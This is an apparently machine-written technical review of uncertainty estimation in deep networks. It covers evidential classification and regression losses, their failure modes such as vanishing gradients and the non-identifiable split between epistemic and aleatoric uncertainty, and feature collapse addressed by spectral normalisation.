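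They then tested the MNIST network on notMNIST, a set of images of letters, and the five-class network on the other five CIFAR-10 classes. No prediction can be right in either test, so the ideal output gives every class equal probability, with an entropy of 2.30 nats for ten classes and 1.61 for five. The evidential network came closer to these values than every other method, though the results are shown as curves without summary figures. The curves cover only unfamiliar images, so a network that gave every class equal probability on all images would look perfect. A separate plot partly addresses this problem by showing that, on familiar images, accuracy rose towards 100% as the network rejected predictions with high vacuity.

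For the adversarial test, Sensoy and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. On the altered digits, dropout was the most accurate but was overconfident even when wrong, whereas the evidential network's wrong predictions had high entropy. The evidential network was also more uncertain about its mistakes on the five-class task. This test is much easier than the 1,000-step attacks on prior networks, and the attack was not designed to keep the uncertainty low.

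### Training images that teach the network nothing

The method works less well with more classes. Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, report that an evidential network with ReLU outputs and the squared-error loss reached only 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, almost 40 percentage points below an ordinary classifier. They attribute the low accuracy to images for which the network outputs no evidence.

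A network learns from an image through the gradient, which measures how the loss would change with each logit $z_c$. By the chain rule, the gradient contains the slope of the function that turns logits into evidence:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_c}\cdot\frac{\partial e_c}{\partial z_c}$$

The slope of a ReLU is zero for negative logits, so an image whose logits are all negative produces zero gradient and has no effect on the weights, even though its label is available. The KL penalty does not fix this, because it acts only on evidence for wrong classes and pushes more images towards this state.

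The squared-error loss also makes the zero-evidence state easy to reach. On a 100-class problem, the loss approaches its maximum of 2 for a confidently wrong prediction but is almost exactly 1 for zero evidence. Removing wrong evidence therefore lowers the loss, but it can leave the image stuck at zero evidence. Pandey and Yu demonstrated this with a training set of just four digits and no KL penalty. The evidential network lost all evidence for two of them and was still at 50% training accuracy after 100 iterations, whereas a softmax network fitted all four.

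Two common alternatives to the ReLU are the softplus, $\ln(1+e^{z})$, and the exponential, $e^{z}$. Their slopes are always positive but approach zero as the evidence does. Pandey and Yu recommend the exponential because it has the steepest slope of the three for negative logits. They also add a term to the loss, $-u\ln e_y$, where $e_y$ is the evidence for the correct class and the vacuity $u$ is treated as a constant during training. With exponential evidence, $\ln e_y$ is the correct class's logit, so the term adds a gradient of magnitude $u$ that pushes this logit up. The vacuity is 1 when there is no evidence and falls as evidence accumulates.

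The table gives their test accuracy on CIFAR-100 in per cent. Sensoy and colleagues had considered the two logarithmic losses and rejected them because they produced excessive beliefs and less stable results.

| Loss | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential | Exponential and extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 31.5 | 15.7 | 43.0 | 75.7 |
| Cross-entropy averaged over the Dirichlet | 68.6 | 74.4 | 76.2 | 76.4 |
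| Negative log of the mean probability | 61.3 | 74.5 | 76.1 | 76.4 |

The extra term makes the squared-error loss work, but a logarithmic loss does nearly as well without it. Exact zeros cannot be the whole explanation either, because softplus never outputs zero and has the worst result in the table. With 100 classes, the first unit of evidence raises the correct class's probability only from 0.01 to about 0.02, so the squared-error loss only weakly pushes the network to start accumulating evidence. Sensoy and colleagues preferred this loss after experiments with five and ten classes, where this problem is much smaller.

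The problem returns when the penalty is strong. Pandey and Yu trained networks for 200 epochs with a final penalty weight of 1 and the logarithmic loss in the table's last row, then counted the training images with a vacuity of at least 0.99. All 50,000 images reached that level with ReLU outputs, and 48,318 did with exponential outputs. Adding the extra term reduced the number to 30.

The gain in OOD detection is smaller. With SVHN as the OOD set, vacuity had an AUROC of 0.743 for the ReLU network, 0.880 for the exponential network and 0.883 with the extra term. An ordinary classifier's top probability had an AUROC of 0.867.

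### Fisher-information weights and R-EDL

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning*, address a problem with ambiguous images. If a scrawled 4 could also be a 9, the network should assign evidence to both. But the image is labeled only "4", so the loss penalizes evidence for 9 just as it would for a clear 4.

Their loss multiplies each class's squared-error and variance terms by the trigamma function $\psi'(\alpha_c)$, the derivative of the digamma function. This weight comes from the Fisher information, which measures how much information the class probabilities carry about the concentrations, and it falls as evidence grows. For concentrations of (9, 2, 1), the weights are about 0.12, 0.64 and 1.64. The first class's share of the loss drops from 60% to 16%, so most of the loss comes from the classes with little evidence.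 This reduces the penalty for keeping evidence for a second plausible class when an image is ambiguous. Another term, based on the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, penalises excessive evidence overall.

*R-EDL* (Chen, Gao and Xu, 2024) changes two other parts of the design. The first is the 1 added to every class's evidence. On a 100-class problem, a network with 100 units of evidence for one class and none for the others gives that class a probability of only 101/200, or about one half. Subjective logic does not require this value to be 1, so R-EDL uses $\alpha_c = e_c + w$ with an adjustable w. With w = 0.1, the same evidence gives a probability of 0.91. R-EDL also drops the variance term, because that term always rewards more evidence and so encourages overconfidence.

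Chen and colleagues keep K/S as the uncertainty score, although with w = 0.1 it equals 10 when there is no evidence. The vacuity would have to be wK/S for the beliefs and the vacuity to sum to 1. Using K/S instead does not affect rankings.

Both papers measure OOD detection by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Perfect separation gives an AUPR of 1. Random guessing gives the fraction of positives in the test set rather than a fixed 0.5, so values for different test sets are not comparable. The results below are for VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10.

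| Method | Accuracy | SVHN, top probability | SVHN, total concentration | CIFAR-100, top probability | CIFAR-100, total concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidential loss | 83.6% | 0.789 | 0.791 | 0.843 | 0.842 |
| Fisher-information weights | 89.2% | 0.833 | 0.830 | 0.854 | 0.848 |
| R-EDL | 90.1% | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.877 | 0.877 |

Accuracy improved most clearly. On SVHN, results with the original loss had a standard deviation of 0.037 across runs, about the size of the gap between the original and Fisher-information versions. Deng and colleagues found larger gains in detection when labelled data were scarce. With five classes and five training images per class, the AUPR rose from 0.765 to 0.825, and using the trigamma weights alone gave 0.818.

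The benefits of R-EDL's two changes largely overlap. Dropping the variance term alone raised accuracy to 88.5%, and setting w to 0.1 alone raised it to 90.0%, almost the full gain from both changes together. Accuracy is sensitive to w, however, and fell to 83.1% at w = 0.01.

In every row of the table, the total concentration $S$ detects foreign images about as well as the top class probability does. This is expected because, when all the evidence is for one class, the top probability in the original method is $1-(K-1)/S$. It then depends only on $S$, so the two scores rank inputs identically. The KL penalty pushes the network towards this pattern. An evidential network can represent the difference between conflict and ignorance, but OOD detection results like these are not evidence that it has learned to do so.

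### No standard recipe

Settings vary considerably among papers that use the evidential loss. In *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024), Chen, Gao and Xu later dropped the KL penalty as well, arguing that it destroys information carried by the amount of evidence. They also credit much of the method's success to output functions that grow more slowly than the exponential function Pandey and Yu recommend. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* replaces the Dirichlet with a more general distribution.

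*UASPL* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the squared-error loss but gives each image its own penalty weight. The weight is the vacuity u if the network classifies the image correctly and 1 − u if it does not, so confident mistakes receive the heaviest penalty. Hofman and colleagues' probly library uses fixed schedules instead, with very different values for its two image datasets.

| Implementation | Final penalty weight | Epochs to reach it |
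|---|---|---|
| Sensoy and colleagues | 1 | 10 |
| Deng and colleagues | 1 | the maximum length of training |
| Hofman and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100 |
| Hofman and colleagues, ImageNet | 0.01 | 5 |

ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes. For both datasets, probly uses exponential evidence with the squared-error loss, a combination that reached only 43% in Pandey and Yu's CIFAR-100 experiment.

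The penalty weight affects what the vacuity means. For an input that belongs to either of two classes with equal probability, the original loss with a weight of 1 is lowest when each concentration is about 1.12, which gives a vacuity of 0.89. With a weight of 0.01, the best concentrations are about 25 and the vacuity is 0.04. These values indicate almost complete ignorance about the input in the first case and almost none in the second. Neither value depends on the amount of training data, which is a central reason Shen and colleagues doubt that evidential losses teach a network epistemic uncertainty.

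## Evidential regression: uncertainty about a mean and a variance

A regression network predicts a number, such as the distance to an object, instead of a class. The usual probabilistic version outputs the mean μ and variance σ² of a Gaussian, and training maximises the likelihood of the observed values under this Gaussian. The variance describes noise in the data, so it covers only aleatoric uncertainty. In *Deep Evidential Regression*, Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019) extended evidential learning to such networks, so that a single pass also estimates the uncertainty in μ and σ² themselves. Like evidential classification, the method needs no OOD data in training.

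### Four outputs

The second-order distribution is now a distribution over pairs (μ, σ²). Amini and colleagues chose the normal-inverse-gamma distribution, which generates an observation y in three steps:

$$\sigma^2\sim\mathrm{InvGamma}(\alpha,\beta),\qquad \mu\sim\mathcal N(\gamma,\;\sigma^2/\nu),\qquad y\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2)$$

For each input the network outputs the four numbers γ, ν, α and β. The first is the centre of the distribution over means, and ν sets how tightly the means cluster around it. The other two set the distribution of the variance, with β as its scale and a larger α making it narrower. The prediction is the average of μ, the aleatoric uncertainty is the average of σ², and the epistemic uncertainty is the variance of μ. Each has a simple formula, so no sampling is necessary:

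$$\text{prediction}=\gamma,\qquad V_{\text{aleatoric}}=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1},\qquad V_{\text{epistemic}}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

With ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 2, the aleatoric variance is 1 and the epistemic variance is 0.25. The epistemic variance is always the aleatoric variance divided by ν, just as the average of n measurements has variance σ²/n. This is why Amini and colleagues interpret ν as a pseudo-count.

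The training data contain values of y but not of μ or σ², so the loss averages over all possible pairs. The result is a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian:

$$p(y)=\mathrm{St}\Big(y;\ \gamma,\ \frac{\beta(1+\nu)}{\nu\alpha},\ 2\alpha\Big)$$

The three arguments after y are the centre, the squared width and the degrees of freedom, which make the tails lighter as they increase. The full loss adds a penalty:

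$$L=-\ln p(y)+\lambda\,|y-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha)$$

Amini and colleagues call 2ν + α the total evidence. Multiplying it by the error gives a penalty that grows with the evidence when the prediction is wrong and is zero when the prediction is exact. Evidential classification instead uses a KL divergence from the flat Dirichlet. That approach does not work for regression, because the KL divergence from a normal-inverse-gamma distribution with zero evidence is undefined, and a version with a small positive amount of evidence was too sensitive to the amount chosen.

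### The original experiments

Amini and colleagues first tested the method on the curve y = x³ with added noise, training on inputs between −4 and 4 and testing between −6 and 6. The epistemic uncertainty was small inside the training range and grew outside it, much as an ensemble's did. Reducing the penalty weight λ shrank the uncertainty outside the range towards zero, and increasing λ inflated it.

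They then tested the evidential network on nine standard benchmark datasets against published results for deep ensembles and dropout. It had the best average log-likelihood on seven and was within the margin of error on the other two. Dropout had the lowest prediction error on six. The evidential network took about 1 millisecond per prediction, compared with 3 to 4 milliseconds for five parallel samples of either baseline.

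The largest experiment was depth estimation, in which a network predicts the depth at every pixel of a single photograph. The training set, NYU Depth v2, had more than 27,000 images of indoor scenes. The table compares the evidential network with an ensemble of five networks and with a dropout network sampled five times. The error is for inverse depth, which the networks were trained to predict.

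| Method | Weights (millions) | Time per image (s) | Root mean squared error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 7.8 | 0.003 | 0.024 | −1.128 |
| Ensemble of five | 39.2 | 0.010 | 0.023 | −1.077 |
| Dropout, five samples | 7.8 | 0.031 | 0.031 | −1.227 |

A regression network is calibrated if, for example, its 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. The calibration error was 0.033 for the evidential network, 0.048 for ensembles and 0.126 for dropout. The evidential network's uncertainty rose on adversarially altered images and on outdoor driving scenes, where the baselines' uncertainty rose about as clearly.

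These results are much better evidence for the total uncertainty than for its division into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The log-likelihood depends only on the Student-t distribution, whose variance is the sum of the two. The calibration test used intervals built from the epistemic value alone. Intervals for measured depths should also allow for noise, so good calibration implies either that there was hardly any noise or that the epistemic value included it.

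In a reply to reviewers, Amini and colleagues agreed that nothing guarantees high epistemic uncertainty far from the training data. They also accepted that the penalty acts on evidence for a wrong value, which is different from a lack of evidence.

### Three quantities for four outputs

The Student-t distribution has only three parameters, but the network has four outputs. The likelihood depends on ν and β only through β(1+ν)/ν, so the data cannot determine them separately. In the table below, α and β(1+ν)/ν both equal 2 throughout.

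| ν | β | Squared width of the Student-t | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.0198 | 1 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 2.02 |

With the same γ, all four rows give the same predictive distribution, so they fit any dataset equally well. But 80% of the variance counts as noise in the first row, while 99% counts as ignorance in the last.

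This is because the gap between y and γ is the sum of two gaps, one between y and μ and one between μ and γ, and a single observation reveals only the sum. Several observations known to share the same μ would separate the two, because those observations differ from each other only through noise. Dai, Adhikari and Wen (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning*, relate the method to type-2 maximum likelihood, a standard technique that fits the parameters of a prior distribution to data. That technique can estimate a spread of means when each mean has several observations, but in evidential regression each input has its own (μ, σ²) and usually a single label.

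The penalty does break the tie, but in a way unrelated to the network's true epistemic uncertainty. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, prove that ν can fall towards zero, with β falling to match, without changing the likelihood. Each step down the table reduces the penalty whenever there is some error, and noisy labels leave some error even with unlimited data. The full loss therefore favours ν → 0, where the aleatoric value vanishes and the epistemic value accounts for all the variance. With unlimited data, all the variance should instead be aleatoric. Bengs and colleagues prove a more general result about losses for second-order predictions, which also covers classification.

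### Why the method still looks good

Trained networks do not reach this limit. Meinert and colleagues repeated the cubic experiment with 50 networks, each trained for 500 epochs on 1,000 points. They reproduced the original result of high epistemic uncertainty outside the training range, and then examined how the outputs changed during training.

The penalty pushes ν down in proportion to the current error, so ν falls fastest where the network is slow to fit the curve. This push weakens as the fit improves, so the errors in the first few epochs largely determine how small ν becomes. Meinert and colleagues conclude that the epistemic output is a proxy for how quickly the network converged at each input. Outside the training range there are no errors to lower ν, so its value is extrapolated. The cubic is steepest at the ends of the range, so slow fitting there may have produced a low ν that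 continues outwards.

The form of the likelihood keeps ν from collapsing completely. Early in training, errors are large, so a wider Student-t distribution fits better, and lowering ν is one way to widen it. Once the width matches the noise, ν can fall further only if β falls with it. The optimiser follows this narrow, curved path slowly, and by then the errors are small. When Meinert and colleagues added a similar penalty to a likelihood that did not contain ν, ν quickly dropped to almost exactly zero, even with a very small λ. The method's good results therefore depend on training ending well before the loss reaches its minimum.

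The aleatoric output was wrong even within the training range. It peaked at about 0.7, although the noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere. The width of the Student-t distribution was close to 3, and Meinert and colleagues therefore propose different formulas for the two uncertainties:

$$u_{\text{aleatoric}}=\sqrt{\frac{\beta(1+\nu)}{\nu\alpha}},\qquad u_{\text{epistemic}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\nu}}$$

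The new aleatoric measure is 1 in every row of the earlier table, so the data do determine it, but the new epistemic measure still ranges from 0.5 to 10. The epistemic measure also has no units, and Meinert and colleagues consider only its relative changes meaningful. They acknowledge that they have not solved the underlying problem.

Another fault is that noise inflates the errors in the penalty, so noisy regions lose evidence even when the network has fitted them well. Meinert and colleagues showed this with a function that is zero except for a very narrow pulse. The standard deviation of the noise was ten times as large to the right of the pulse as to the left, and a network trained with the original loss gave lopsided epistemic uncertainty around the pulse. They then divided the error by the predicted noise level and replaced the Student-t with a Gaussian, which made the epistemic uncertainty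 symmetric. On the cubic, however, results with this loss varied considerably more between training runs. Amini and colleagues had also standardised the error in their test with uneven noise, though not in their main experiments.

In the depth task, Meinert and colleagues found that the original epistemic value was almost the same as the Student-t width, their measure of aleatoric uncertainty. The new epistemic measure was less useful. They also trained an ordinary Gaussian network with no second-order outputs. Its standard deviation was well calibrated after 26,000 iterations. After 45,000, it was less well calibrated but better at separating indoor scenes from outdoor ones. Detection on this benchmark may therefore depend little on the evidential part of the method. They call the method a heuristic, but still consider it valuable when high uncertainty simply means that a person makes the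 decision instead.

### Inputs with vanishing gradients

Pandey and Yu found that a classification network learns nothing from images for which it produces no evidence. Evidential regression has a similar problem, which *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2024) locates where α is close to 1. Both uncertainties become very large there because they have α − 1 in the denominator.

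The network computes α as 1 + softplus(o), where o is a raw output. An α near 1 means that o is strongly negative, where the softplus is almost flat. The gradients of the likelihood and the penalty therefore nearly vanish, and the network can hardly correct its excessive uncertainty. Ye and colleagues add another term to the loss:

$$L_U=-\,|y-\gamma|\,\ln\!\big(e^{\alpha-1}-1\big)$$

The logarithm undoes the softplus, so the term equals −|y−γ|o. Its gradient in o is −|y−γ| everywhere, so the term pushes α upwards wherever the prediction is wrong.

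To test the term, Ye and colleagues started some depth-estimation networks with α close to 1. The calibration error was 0.226 with the original loss and 0.024 with the new term. When networks started normally, the errors were 0.137 and 0.029. But Amini and colleagues had reported 0.033 for the original loss on the same dataset, so the benefit for a network that starts normally is uncertain.

The new term also works against the original penalty, because it raises α in proportion to the error while the penalty lowers it. It acts on all inputs, including those that never had a gradient problem. Since it contains neither ν nor β, it does not help separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

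### What users rely on the numbers for

Some applications need only a ranking of uncertainties. Rajakrishnan, Desell and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning*, train game-playing agents that store past moves and learn from them repeatedly. The agent stores a rewarded move twice if its epistemic uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The threshold starts at the 99th percentile of the network's recent uncertainty values, so multiplying them all by a constant would make no difference. In four of five simplified Atari games, the better of two settings outscored a similar agent without double storage, for example by 258 to 222 in Space Invaders. It scored lower in the fifth game and in two of four other tasks. The scores show that the ranking can be useful, but a measure of prediction error or noise might also have helped.

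Their penalty adds 1/β to the total evidence. This stops ν from falling to zero, because β would have to fall with it and 1/β would grow without limit. For the fit in the earlier table, the split with the lowest penalty is now at ν = 0.5, where the aleatoric value is 0.67 and the epistemic value is 1.33. This split is the same for ten training examples as for ten million, but it changes if the target is measured in centimetres instead of metres.

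Particle physicists report an error bar with each prediction, so they need more than a ranking. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) tests networks that replace slow calculations of scattering amplitudes, which determine how likely each outcome of a particle collision is. It compares the usual penalty with a fixed rule, ν = 2α, that leaves three free outputs for the three quantities in the likelihood. The two methods were equally accurate on clean data, but the penalty gave significantly worse results when the data contained a noisy region. The rule is still only a convention, and it sets the ratio of epistemic to aleatoric variance to 1/(2α), so the split depends on how heavy the tails of the Student-t distribution are.

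The physicists also removed all training data from a band of collision energies. The epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble rose inside the gap, and that of a Bayesian neural network, which puts a probability distribution over its weights, rose both inside and outside it. Both of the evidential network's uncertainties stayed flat. Its predictions in the gap remained good because the amplitude varies little there, but its uncertainties clearly failed to reflect the missing data. This failure fits the convergence explanation, since a nearly flat function has little structure that a network would be slow to fit.

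The size of the epistemic value also matters in computed tomography (CT), which reconstructs an image of the body from X-ray measurements. *ELECTRIC* (2026) uses it to control how strongly a network's expected image influences the reconstruction, while a separate term accounts for measurement noise. Two rows of the earlier table that fit the data equally well could therefore lead to different images. *ELECTRIC* cautions that the four outputs need not form an exact Bayesian posterior, and that their usefulness must be shown through calibration and reconstruction quality.

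*PEEL* (Wang, 2026) instead obtains the missing information by measuring the noise. Wang first trains a CT network on the likelihood alone, which fixes γ, α and the combination β(1+ν)/ν. Wang then freezes this network, simulates repeated scans of the same object with fresh noise, and takes the variance of the reconstructions as the aleatoric uncertainty. A small additional network learns to predict that variance from one scan, and β and ν can then be calculated. In the earlier table the total variance is 2, so a measured noise variance of 0.4 would leave 1.6 as epistemic, which corresponds to the row with ν = 0.25.

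The predicted noise variances had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.95 with reference values from 400 repeated scans, in tests on 30 simulated objects at five X-ray doses. Wang trained with one random seed and tested only on objects like those in training. The epistemic value is what remains after subtraction, so it includes any errors in the other estimates. Wang had no reference values to check it against.

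## Feature collapse and the constraints meant to prevent it

Distance-based methods fail when a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same feature vectors as familiar ones. This is called feature collapse, and ordinary training does not penalize it.

### How the difference gets lost

A classifier's training loss depends only on how well the network separates the training classes. Suppose two classes of points in the plane are centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The horizontal coordinate is enough to tell them apart, so a feature extractor can output only this coordinate without increasing the training loss. But it then gives the point (2, 50), which is far from all the data, the same feature as the centre of the second class.

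In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) demonstrate feature collapse in a network trained on two round clusters of points. When they passed a grid of unrelated points through the network, the feature extractor squeezed the plane onto a single line and mapped a marked point from a region without training data onto one of the classes.

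In another test, the classes were two interlocking crescents, known as the two moons. A softmax network was certain everywhere except near the boundary between them. Replacing the softmax with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training points, still left the network certain far from the data when the feature extractor was unconstrained. DUE, proposed by van Amersfoort and colleagues, combines a Gaussian process with a constrained feature extractor and was certain only near the crescents.

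A better score cannot undo feature collapse. If two inputs have the same feature vector, any score computed from it, whether a distance, a density or the disagreement among several output layers, is the same for both. If the vectors are very close, a score could magnify the difference between them, but it would also magnify the ordinary variation among familiar inputs.

Some training objectives reward merging features. When a Gaussian process and a feature extractor are trained together by maximum likelihood, the objective contains the term −½ ln|K|, where K is the matrix of similarities between the training points' features. For two points with similarity ρ, the determinant |K| is 1 − ρ², so the term grows without limit as their features merge. Van Amersfoort and colleagues argue that this can make the likelihood arbitrarily large if the model also sets the label noise to zero. Their argument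 covers only training points, so it doesn't show where unfamiliar points land in feature space.

### A limit on both sides

The usual remedy is a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which requires the feature extractor f to neither stretch nor shrink distances beyond fixed factors:

$$L_1\,\|x_1-x_2\|\;\le\;\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|\;\le\;L_2\,\|x_1-x_2\|,\qquad 0<L_1\le L_2$$

The lower limit makes the features sensitive to the input. The points (2, 0) and (2, 50) are 50 apart, so their features must be at least 50 L₁ apart, which rules out the collapse in the example. The upper limit makes the features smooth, so a slight change to an image cannot move its feature vector far. Smoothness helps the classifier generalise, and without it the model could treat a new photograph of a familiar object as unfamiliar.

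One way to encourage both properties is a two-sided gradient penalty, an extra term in the training loss:

$$\lambda\,\big(\|\nabla_x f(x)\|-1\big)^2$$

The gradient measures how fast the output changes as the input changes, and the penalty discourages values above or below the target of 1. DUQ, a 2020 method that scores inputs by their distance to class centroids, uses such a penalty. The penalty is a soft constraint, and van Amersfoort and colleagues found it sensitive to the weight λ. It is also slow to compute because training must differentiate a gradient. In their comparison, DUQ's runtime was 3.5 times that of a standard network.

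A more basic weakness of the penalty is that the size of a gradient does not show which directions the network ignores. In the example with two classes in the plane, the horizontal coordinate has a gradient of length 1 everywhere, so using it as the only feature incurs no penalty, even though this discards the vertical coordinate completely.

### Spectral normalisation

DUE limits how far each layer can stretch its input instead. So do SNGP, which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, and DDU, from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* by Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021). All three rely on residual networks, whose blocks add a correction g(x) to their own input:

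$$f(x)=x+g(x)$$

The input passes straight through, so a block can lose information only if g cancels it. Suppose that g stretches distances by at most a factor c, with c below 1. The difference between two outputs is the difference between the inputs plus the difference between the corrections. The second part is at most c times as long as the first, so it can cancel or add at most that much:

$$(1-c)\,\|x-y\|\;\le\;\|f(x)-f(y)\|\;\le\;(1+c)\,\|x-y\|$$

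The correction g(x) = −cx reaches the lower limit exactly. Liu and colleagues note that a gradient penalty suits residual blocks poorly, because requiring x + g(x) to have a gradient of length 1 can push g towards zero, so that the block returns its input unchanged.

To keep c small, it is enough to control the weight matrices in g, since a ReLU never increases a distance. The most that a matrix W can stretch any vector is its spectral norm, or largest singular value. Power iteration estimates it as follows:

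1. Start with a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute Wv and rescale the result to length 1, giving u.
3. Compute Wᵀu and rescale the result to length 1, giving a new v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as often as needed, then take the length of Wv as the estimate.

Each round turns v closer to the direction that W stretches most. Suppose W triples horizontal lengths and leaves vertical lengths unchanged. If v starts out diagonal, the estimate is 2.24 before the first round, 2.98 after it and 2.9998 after the second. The weights change little between training steps, so one round per step is usually enough if each step starts with the v from the one before.

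If the estimate exceeds the limit, spectral normalisation multiplies the whole matrix by the limit divided by the estimate. With a limit of 0.9, the stretches of 3 and 1 in the example become 0.9 and 0.3. The estimate is never above the true norm, so a layer can slightly exceed its limit. For convolutions wider than one pixel, van Amersfoort and colleagues use an approximation that also tends to underestimate the norm.

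Batch normalisation can undo the constraint. It standardises each channel and then multiplies it by a learned scale γ, which scales distances in that channel by |γ|/√Var. In ordinary trained networks, van Amersfoort and colleagues found factors of up to about 12, with 95% above 1. SNGP constrains only the convolutions, whereas DUE also shrinks γ to keep the largest factor within the limit.

### What remains of the guarantee

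The limits multiply from block to block. With c = 0.9, they allow ten blocks to multiply a distance by anything from 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰, to 1.9¹⁰, or about 613. Two inputs at a distance of 1 could therefore have features only 10⁻¹⁰ apart, which no practical score would distinguish, so the formal guarantee is of little use. This is the worst case, in which every block contracts the same difference as much as it can, and real networks may do far better.

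Image classifiers do not even have this guarantee. DUE used a limit of 0.95 for its toy problems and regression task, but 3 for CIFAR-10, because that was the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives a range of 3 to 6 for earlier work, including SNGP and DDU. These limits apply to each layer, so in a block with two convolutions, each limited to 3, g can stretch distances by up to a factor of 9.

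Once c reaches 1, the lower limit 1 − c is zero or negative, so it no longer constrains the layer. The correction g(x) = −x is then allowed, and the layer's output, x + g(x), is zero for every input. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that convolutional layers needed a looser limit than their theory permits, and suggest that a different mechanism may preserve distances.

Downsampling invalidates the guarantee for any value of c. Image networks shrink their feature maps with depth, and Smith and colleagues prove that no function with fewer outputs than inputs can be bi-Lipschitz. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers and DUE's feature vector has 640, so around any image there are at least 2,432 independent directions in which a small enough step leaves the features almost unchanged. Many tiny steps along such directions can lead far from the image while changing the features as little as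 desired.

However, the theorem covers every possible array of pixels, and natural photographs are a tiny fraction of these. Liu and colleagues point out that a network can greatly reduce the dimension of its inputs and still approximately preserve distances if the data lie on a much simpler surface within the input space. This defence is reasonable for familiar images but weaker for OOD inputs, which may not lie on that surface.

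### Why spectral normalisation may still help

Smith and colleagues offer the best theoretical case for spectral normalisation in image networks. A convolution that halves the resolution is the same as an ordinary convolution followed by discarding every second pixel in each direction. Discarding pixels destroys an image's high frequencies (fine detail) but can preserve its low frequencies (broad areas of light and colour). It therefore matters whether the residual blocks preserve low-frequency differences until the network downsamples.

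They prove that a block does so under two conditions. Its correction g must stretch distances by a factor of less than 1, and the difference between the two inputs must be mainly low-frequency. For a whole network, the second condition must also hold at every intermediate layer.

The experiments used residual networks on three image datasets. The theorem requires g to reduce the low-frequency distance between two images, and the table gives the share of cases in which it did. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, this condition held in 86% of cases for the images themselves, but in only 18% to 54% for intermediate features. The theorem's conclusion held much more often than the condition.

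| Limit on the stretch | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row weakens the case for loose limits. Networks without spectral normalisation did about as well as those with a limit of 6 or 9, so the preserved distances seem to come largely from the residual architecture and ordinary training. The test also used only images from the datasets the networks had learned from, so it does not cover images from other datasets. Smith and colleagues searched for pairs of images that were far apart but had nearly identical features, and found them. Low-pass filters between the blocks prevented low-frequency examples of this kind but greatly reduced accuracy.

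Liu and colleagues provide more direct evidence by training SNGP with and without spectral normalisation on the same architecture. The scores are AUPR for OOD detection.

| Trained on | Tested against | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.976 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.887 | 0.905 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.876 | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.746 | 0.801 |

The gains are modest on CIFAR-10 and larger on CIFAR-100. Other papers report much larger improvements, but from experiments that also changed the architecture. With one Gaussian process method, van Amersfoort and colleagues raised the AUROC for detecting SVHN from 0.498 to 0.959. The unconstrained network was a VGG-19, which has no residual connections, and the constrained one was a residual network.

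Mukhoti and colleagues made a similar comparison with handwritten digits as the familiar data and pictures of clothing as the OOD data. The feature densities of the two sets overlapped in VGG-16 and LeNet but not in a residual network with spectral normalisation. They note that residual connections alone make a network sensitive to its input. Postels and colleagues found only a weak link between the strength of some constraints and the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

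### Pixel distance is not meaning

Even a perfect bi-Lipschitz network would preserve a distance that is a poor measure of how much an image's content has changed. Spectral normalisation controls Euclidean distance, which for images is calculated from differences between pixel values. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 moves it a distance of 5.5, while changing every value in a six-by-six-pixel patch by 0.5, enough to alter or hide a small object, moves it 5.2. Postels and colleagues argue that it is hard to choose a suitable fixed distance for such data, and that a poor choice can make the features lose useful information or become too sensitive to irrelevant changes.

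Liu and colleagues want the constraint to hold for a meaningful distance, such as how much two sentences differ in content. They argue that the two limits usually achieve this, because the upper limit suppresses irrelevant changes and the lower limit preserves relevant ones. But the limits apply equally to all changes of the same Euclidean size, so any preference for relevant changes has to come from the classification loss, which also causes the collapse.

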